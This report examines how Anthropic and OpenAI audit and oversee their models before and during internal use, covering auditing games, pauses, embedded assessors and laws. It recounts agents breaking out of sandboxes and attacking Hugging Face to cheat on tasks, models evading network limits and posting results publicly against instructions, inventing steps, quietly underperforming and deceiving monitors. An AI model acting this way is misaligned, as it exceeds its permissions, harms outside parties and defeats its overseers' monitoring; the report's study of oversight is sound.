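| Subtle misalignment, in versions of Sonnet 4 trained much as Anthropic trains its real models | The automated auditor, then a brief human review | 4 of 4 |
| Open sabotage, in versions of Sonnet 4.5 | A human with the automated auditor | 3 of 3 |
| Bugs and flaws inserted into code, but only in circumstances that the audit did not recreate | Anthropic's alignment audit | 0 of 1 |

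Anthropic writes that auditing succeeded in every exercise before the last. That is true of each exercise as a whole, but the automated auditor missed three of the ten models in the second row. Anthropic considers one of those misses relevant to sabotage, because the model was quietly underperforming at research in a way that looked like ordinary weakness. In the third row, the human review also found worrying behaviour in all four comparison models, though less of it.

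Anthropic considers the failure in the last row consistent with its view that an alignment assessment may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs during testing or internal use. It adds that its separate monitoring of models in use detected the failure. Both points are fair, and the company deserves credit for publishing the failure. But the first point implies that a clean audit is weak evidence about behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, and such behaviour could begin when customers use the model in a new way.

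The table adds up to 15 of 19 models, or 79%, but that average is not very informative because the flaws differed widely in difficulty. The individual results are also uncertain. Auditors who catch only 37% of flawed models would catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and a result of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

A developer could better estimate how accurately its evaluators identify flawed models by repeating one exercise on a larger scale. Suppose a small group outside the evaluation team prepares 30 models, 20 with planted flaws and ten without. Working with their usual methods and deadline, the evaluators flag 14 of the flawed models and two of the clean ones. Their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%, and their false-alarm rate is 20%. The exercise needs clean models because without them an evaluator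 who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

These two rates determine how much a good result should reassure anyone. If 100 of 1,000 new models had a serious hidden flaw, evaluators would pass 30 flawed models and 720 clean ones at the rates above. About 4% of the models that passed would still be flawed, which is lower than the original 10% but far from proof of safety. If the true detection rate were 46%, the figure would be 7%. Evaluators would also flag 70 flawed models and 180 clean ones, so only 28% of flagged models would have the flaw. A flag should therefore hold the release and start an investigation, but it should not decide the matter by itself.

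The average can also hide a weakness. If ten of the planted flaws were easy to find and ten were hard, evaluators could reach 70% by finding all the easy flaws and only four (40%) of the hard ones. A risk report should give the rate for each type of flaw and base any claim that a model has no subtle hidden goals on the 40% rate.

The same method can test the red team. Someone outside it inserts ten errors into a copy of the draft risk report, such as a result from the wrong snapshot, an omitted failure or a threshold that differs from the pre-registered one. If the team finds six, it probably misses a good share of real errors too. The person who planted the errors keeps a list of them and makes sure none reaches the decision-makers.

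Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many genuine errors a draft contains. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six of these are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the errors the first one found. If her ten are also about half of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many animals in a later catch carry the mark.

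This calculation assumes that the reviewers do not tend to notice the same things. If nine of the errors they found were the same, the estimated total would fall to about 13, which is also the number they would have found between them. The draft would look free of further errors, even if both reviewers had the same blind spot and had missed a dozen more.

### Shared assumptions and shared equity

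Colleagues often have the same blind spots. During the 2025 pilot, staff at Anthropic had misunderstood each other about whether training might have affected what the model revealed in its reasoning. The company says this became clear only when METR asked about it. The field is also small. Bowman led the writing of the pilot report and was the auditor in the game with the saboteurs, while Hubinger reviewed the pilot and co-wrote the paper on the game. People who build the evidence together are less likely to question an assumption they share, though none of this suggests bad faith.

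Omissions are especially hard to notice because the draft contains no claim for a reviewer to attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one. When Anthropic published its first regular risk report in February 2026, it had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. In August it corrected this and raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have caused real harm, but said that similar undiscovered problems now seemed more likely. This was mainly a failure to protect against misuse, so alignment reviewers might not have thought to look for it, while someone who managed the contractors might have spotted it quickly. A red team should therefore bring in someone from another department for each review and ask them to list what the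 draft leaves out.

An AI model can be a useful extra reviewer, but it does not remove the problem. One of Anthropic's system cards includes such a review, in a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". A model can read far more transcripts than a person can, but if it is closely related to the model under test, it may have the same faults and fail to recognize them.

Shares in the company give red-team members the conflict of interest described earlier. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewing organisations, the people who carry out the review and those people's managers from having a financial interest in the company, but it has no such rule for internal reviewers. Barring internal reviewers from owning shares might make it hard to recruit good people, but a developer could offer them cash of equal value instead. It should also give them the same protection from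 product and research managers as other evaluators.

Finally, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because someone has told the auditors to look. In April 2026, the month Anthropic published its detection record, one of its models was involved in a real incident during testing. The office of US Representative Casar wrote in a letter that, by Anthropic's own account, the incident went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar is a critic, but the letter relies on dates that Anthropic supplied. An auditing game would probably not have exposed this weakness, because auditors in a game know to examine the transcripts.

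In August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents disclosed that summer had made the company less certain.

Developers can make their tests more realistic by including flaws that nobody planted. They could keep snapshots of models that turned out to misbehave and mix them, unlabelled, with the other models in an auditing game. OpenAI could include the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, though auditors might recognise it, so less publicised failures would be better. If evaluators catch 14 of 20 planted flaws but only two of six natural ones, the developer should use the lower rate to decide how much to trust a clean assessment.

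## Checks before a model is used inside the company

A model has usually been running inside the company for months before a safety group votes on its release. Developers train it on tasks that involve writing and running code, test it with tools that connect to other computers, and let staff use it before customers do. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic saw, the model used the access only to finish its task. Still, at that rate a million training episodes would include about 100 successes, all before anyone applied a release criterion.

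At this stage, commercial pressure comes mainly from the desire for faster research. A new model helps staff build the next one, so every day without it slows the company down. The researchers who want to use the model may also be the ones who judge whether it is ready. Outsiders seldom learn that a company has started using a model internally, so they can rarely object.

### The Hugging Face incident

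In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents meant to work alone in closed environments found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack with METR, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and found that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

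The agents were mostly trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release check, however strict, would have examined it.

OpenAI had safeguards that would probably have helped, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and software could cut a model's rate of attacks on surrounding systems more than 100-fold. It was also monitoring models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

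Staff also had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced a 27 June alert from a security tool to the agents but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. The security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI discovered the wider attack on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a breach.

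There is no public evidence that anyone pressured the on-call staff to keep the evaluation going on 27 June. But stopping a test disrupts work immediately, while letting it run may seem harmless. Without a rule for which events must stop a run, the person who wants to stop it has to justify the interruption.

OpenAI handled another internal model better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work alone for very long periods. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and posted the results on a public website. Existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour, but staff noticed because OpenAI had limited and monitored the model's use. They paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sessions,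 and then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its investigators connected its own agents to the Hugging Face attack.

### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use internet-connected tools, and let them resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 7 August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause had contributed to the delay in Astra's release, so these measures had a commercial cost.

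OpenAI also introduced a blocking alignment evaluation, which Astra had to pass before internal use. This is a better default than letting staff start using the model while evaluators look for problems. But OpenAI has not published the tests, the pass mark, how much time evaluators get or who, if anyone, can override a failure. If the head of research can waive the evaluation for an urgent project, it offers little protection from commercial pressure.

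OpenAI's rule for stopping work already under way is clearer. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 27 June, staff looked for a reason to stop a run, but this rule requires them to have a reason to continue. An agent could still work for an hour before anyone has to act, and OpenAI has not said what happens if the three teams disagree. A sensible arrangement would let any one team pause a run but require the safety and security teams to agree before it restarts. OpenAI says its new procedures specify who can stop a run or approve a restart, but it has not said who they are.

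Monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. If monitored work took up 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring would add about 6% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors and will not pass the cost on to customers. The money presumably comes from the research budget, so managers who need more computing power for experiments will be tempted to monitor less. OpenAI has called on California to require such monitoring by law, which would also stop rivals from saving money by skipping it.

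### The halt of September 2026

The new procedures soon failed to stop a training run automatically. On 20 September, an agent in training searched for information about a person, but its search tool returned irrelevant results. It found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. According to La Opinión's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026), the monitors detected this about 15 minutes later and a person responded within three minutes. The automatic stop then failed, and staff halted the run by hand only after about two and a half hours.

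If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have stopped about 45 minutes after the agent first got out. It continued for more than an hour and a half beyond that.

In its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI wrote that its safety case was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection alone did not stop the run. Before each large run, a developer should therefore trigger a false alarm on a harmless job and time how long the job takes to stop.

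OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but it responded more broadly. It paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also abandoned training of the model involved. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

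Work resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident. The wider halt was shorter, because OpenAI decided on it only after 25 September, according to the Associated Press report in AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

A pause of less than a week may have been long enough, since the agents could test the defences around the clock. But OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*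 (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, which lets staff follow what models are running inside the company and stop it quickly.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Several months before OpenAI's July incident, Anthropic introduced a check that takes place before a model is used internally. Previously, its staff could use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, the company kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers.

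During that time, people from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, according to Anthropic. They replayed a week of real requests from internal coding work, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. They combined their findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they caught the model inventing steps it had not carried out.

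The review missed the most concerning kinds of behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring the model's use inside the company. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during that use, nearly all with early versions of the model. It later published the review's failure and the causes. The 24-hour limit had encouraged testers to look for blatant faults, and they had not put the model under enough pressure in long tasks.

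More time would help, but evaluators also need to run many sessions to catch rare behavior. Suppose a model does something destructive in one of every 10,000 long sessions. Evaluators would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If each session lasts six hours, only four rounds fit into a day, so finishing in one day would mean running 7,500 sessions at once.

Anthropic also found that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole company gives a model. A developer could address this by widening access in stages, for example from 20 people to 200 and then to everyone, with full monitoring throughout and a new decision at each stage about whether to continue. Researchers would get some early use of the model, which should make the wait easier to defend.

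Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, which is right because a check that catches only blatant faults is better than no check. But research leaders benefit most from early access, so they should not be the only people who can lift the block.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two further measures. Under one, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches.

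The rule addresses the pressure for research speed, because if capabilities researchers have to wait 14 days whatever the tests show, they gain nothing by hurrying the evaluators during that time. The exemption is harder to police, because a tool that makes training more reliable could serve safety and capabilities equally well. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides whether a project counts as safety or capabilities work. Letting an outside evaluator see a log of every exempt project would make abuse easier to spot.

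The second measure delays pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants the time to improve security and alignment. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

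This was a change of position. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to sell shares. The November announcement was therefore less new than it sounded, but the filing makes the delay more credible because a false filing would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought, because an index provider was adding the stock that day, but they evidently did not react badly to the delay.

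WSOC-TV reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay holds up only one stage of work at one company, and its rivals can carry on. Anthropic could still use the time well. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, wrote on X that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. By that measure, Anthropic should be judged on what it fixes by January, but it has not published a list of what must be fixed.

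### Who can waive the checks

| Check | Who can waive or end it | What the developer has published about the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training holds, July and August | Apparently OpenAI's management | General security and alignment requirements, without pass marks |
| OpenAI's blocking evaluation before internal use | OpenAI has not said | Nothing |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | The three teams, by establishing that an alert is false | The time limit and the standard of proof |
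| OpenAI's September halt | Apparently OpenAI's management | Two conditions: a confirmed repair and more testing |
| Anthropic's 24-hour review | Research leaders | The kinds of test, but no pass marks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Apparently Anthropic's management | The length and the exemptions |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Apparently Anthropic's management | A minimum length, then Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |

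The 30-minute rule is the strongest as written because it specifies what must happen when staff are unsure. Most of the others depend on the judgment of managers who want the work to resume. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

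The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's review of the July incident, according to OpenAI (2026), and it now oversees the safety reviews between stages of development. Neither company has published a rule that requires directors to approve a waiver of a check before internal use. A developer could start by reporting every waiver to a board committee within a day, including who granted it and why.

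### Keeping models internal

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources said the most advanced internal systems sometimes gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and some feared executives would put profits first.

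An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, so it is hard to know how common these doubts are or how serious the behaviour was. But the account fits what OpenAI has published about Astra's ability to evade its monitors.

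Anthropic's reply is correct, and it applies to any model that a company withholds from release. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers, but it would not protect OpenAI's own systems if staff continued to use the model. Keeping a model internal also avoids the scrutiny of a launch, such as a system card and testing by customers, while the company can still use the model to speed up its research. A developer that keeps a model internal should apply its full release criteria before staff begin using it, and give its safety group the same power to delay internal use as it would have to delay a launch.

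## Outside reviewers and legal requirements

Nearly everyone who runs the checks described so far works for the developer, which can overrule, reassign or dismiss them. Outside reviewers work for someone else, and although they can seldom stop a launch, they can publish what they find and may notice things that staff have stopped noticing. Lawmakers have also begun to ask how developers organise their checks, but most of the rules require a company to describe its safeguards rather than adopt particular ones.

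### What outsiders can find

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. The AI agents it relied on for the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. Having to share the files with METR exposed the gap before METR had reviewed the missing transcripts.

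Outsiders also check details that insiders take on trust. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was small, so one answer mattered. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one to keep the criticism visible after the correction.

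An outside reviewer can also compare companies, whereas an internal red team rarely sees how a rival handles the same problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside each company.

### The terms of a review

Six terms largely decide how much an outside review is worth:

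- **Access.** A reviewer who sees only the published report can test its logic but not its facts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of an earlier report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.
- **Scope.** A reviewer hired to examine the alignment tests may never learn that an executive overrode one of them.
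- **Pay.** A reviewer who needs the next contract has a reason to be gentle. METR lives on donations and takes no fee, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but companies do give it access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its own research.
- **Redaction.** Companies have good reasons to remove customers' data or details that would help an attacker. The term to look for is a closed list of what they may remove, because "sensitive information" can cover anything embarrassing.
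- **Delay.** A finding that appears after the next model has launched can't influence that launch.
- **The right to say what was withheld.** If a reviewer can say that a company removed evidence, and whether the conclusion depended on it, readers know how far to trust the rest.

The company gives up little by agreeing to the last term, because the reviewer does not have to reveal the material. METR held this right in its November review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, but not in a pilot at OpenAI that summer.

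### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with nearly the same access as an employee. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded assessors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's version began in October with six people from METR. They have company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only material in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may then describe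 what kind of material is missing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR may also object publicly to the cut.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's outside reviewers. Reviewers on the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is on the top tier so far.

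OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, and each has a defined task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
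- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks on site reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analysing models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for this work, though Goodfire will also publish.

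Transluce's task is the closest to the subject of internal safeguards, since it is assessing the assessment.

Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Companies have reason to worry that evaluators who work inside several developers could carry secrets from one to another.

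| Review | Access | Length | Control over publication | What the reviewer can say about limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, with tools like those of Anthropic's risk staff | Ongoing | Cuts in listed categories, no veto | The kind of material removed, and whether METR agrees |
| METR on Anthropic's August misalignment case | The internal risk report only | One review | Anthropic could veto or redact anything, but did neither | METR disclosed these terms and that nothing was cut |
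| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | One researcher each, with access to code, documents and some staff | Three weeks | A broad public summary, with redactions | They could not disclose individual redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, within an agreed scope | Four months | Redactions and requests for delay | The conditions and limits of its work |

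The public version of a review can leave out much of what the company receives. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two nonprofits that ran the pilot said they expected more openness in future, and Apollo's terms are an improvement.

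Critics say that OpenAI's programme still falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

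That rule could defeat much of the purpose of being on site. An evaluator who thinks her manager has buried a result is unlikely to tell an outsider if the company has to join the conversation first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can obtain official statements about things they have learned informally. It also said that it expects to deepen these relationships, and pointed out that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet.

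In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased with the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but he concluded that the arrangement did not amount to employee-level access, which seems right. Anthropic's terms are clearly stronger on paper, at least for METR, but OpenAI has brought in four organisations with different methods, so its programme depends less on any one organisation's judgment.

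Neither programme gives assessors a vote on a release, and timing may also limit their influence. A four-month project that starts in mid-November ends in mid-March. If major models appear about every 110 days, as an estimate cited earlier suggests, Apollo's public report may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring any serious interim finding to reach the safety group and the board committee within a day, and by treating it as grounds for a hold.

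### METR's review of the misalignment case

In August 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about its July models, but METR reached this conclusion on different grounds (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 20 October 2026).

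The eight claims in Anthropic's case cover what its models can do, what they are inclined to do and what would stop them. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe.

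This disagreement matters little for the July models but a lot for their successors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer gives a model a 5% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe covertly, a 10% chance of having a hidden inclination to try, and a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.15%, though the three chances may not be independent. A more sceptical reviewer, who puts the last two figures at 30% and 60%, gets 0.9%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the first estimate rises to 1.5% and the second to 9%. The two reviewers might therefore agree that the current model's risk is low and still disagree about whether the company is ready for its next model.

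METR found the rest of the case weak. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This criticism is more serious because a method that would give a "low" rating whatever the actual risk provides decision-makers with no warning.

One possible weakness in Anthropic's argument is how it combines its evidence. Anthropic thinks severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" based on four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and the alignment assessment. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is sound if they could fail for different reasons, but it adds much less if a model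 that hides its goals well could defeat several of them at once.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic about it. The examples may have been too sensitive to publish, but Anthropic could still have stated in the public version, without revealing much, that the omitted evidence was less favourable.

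Anthropic's policy requires internal feedback, but the final report contained evidence that METR considered inadequate for its purpose. Anthropic's reviewers may have missed the problems, raised them and been overruled, or disagreed with METR. Outsiders can't tell which because Anthropic has not published the feedback. The remedy depends on what happened. Anthropic would need better reviewers if they missed the problems, or would need to give them more power if managers dismissed their objections.

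METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on the internal risk report, so METR could test the report's argument but was poorly placed to discover anything the report left out. METR began work before Anthropic announced the new access terms, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a reviewer should not have to depend on the goodwill of the company it criticises.

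### Who chooses the reviewer

Permission to publish is a weaker safeguard if the company can pick a lenient reviewer or replace a strict one. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it promised only to "work towards" regular public outside review of its risk reports, as Mowshowitz noted. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers, so the managers who wrote the report no longer have sole control over who examines it.

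The Trust's power is useful mainly if it asks for reviews managers would rather avoid. No review is publicly known to have begun at the Trust's request. A stronger rule would let the Trust appoint a reviewer directly and would prevent managers from ending the engagement early.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. It names Accenture, a consultancy, as another evaluator. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so an assessor should ask how the two companies keep the review separate from that partnership.

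Outside reviewers can also have personal ties to the companies they assess. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Professional rules would often disqualify a financial auditor with ties like these.

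METR published unfavourable findings about Anthropic in May, October and November, so friendship has evidently not stopped it from publishing criticism. Friendship might still affect how suspicious a reviewer is, which is harder for outsiders to see.

Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike a bank, though, Anthropic can dismiss its reviewer, because METR is there by invitation. METR's main protection is that its dismissal would be widely noticed.

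### Duties to describe and duties to have

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

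SB 53 does not require an independent head of evaluation, a safety group with the power to hold a release, or any outside reviewer. A company could comply by publishing a framework in which the head of product decides everything. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, so a promise made there is enforceable in a way that a promise in a blog post is not. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the company to promise as little as possible.

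Policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that Anthropic created a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended both documents as leaving necessary flexibility. An assessor should compare the two, because a safeguard that appears only in the voluntary policy may have no legal force under SB 53.

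SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The law could therefore penalize an executive who hides a failed test, but rarely one who has sincerely convinced himself that the evidence supports a convenient conclusion. Such motivated reasoning is probably a more common problem than deliberate concealment.

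New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An office with its own staff may be better able to notice when a company departs from its framework.

The European Union goes furthest on structure. Its AI Act places duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The Code asks companies to assign four responsibilities, which resemble the three lines of defence with a board committee on top:

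- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to those who create them, such as the heads of research and product.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks whether the other arrangements work.
- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.

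Signatories also agree to provide enough staff, money and computing power, and to give risk assessors enough independence to encourage unbiased judgments. They must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable.

OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety in July 2026, and Anthropic made its chief science officer responsible for its scaling policy. Either choice could conflict with the Code's rule on monitoring, though each company may have given the monitoring duty to someone else. An assessor should ask each company for the name and job description of the person who has that duty.

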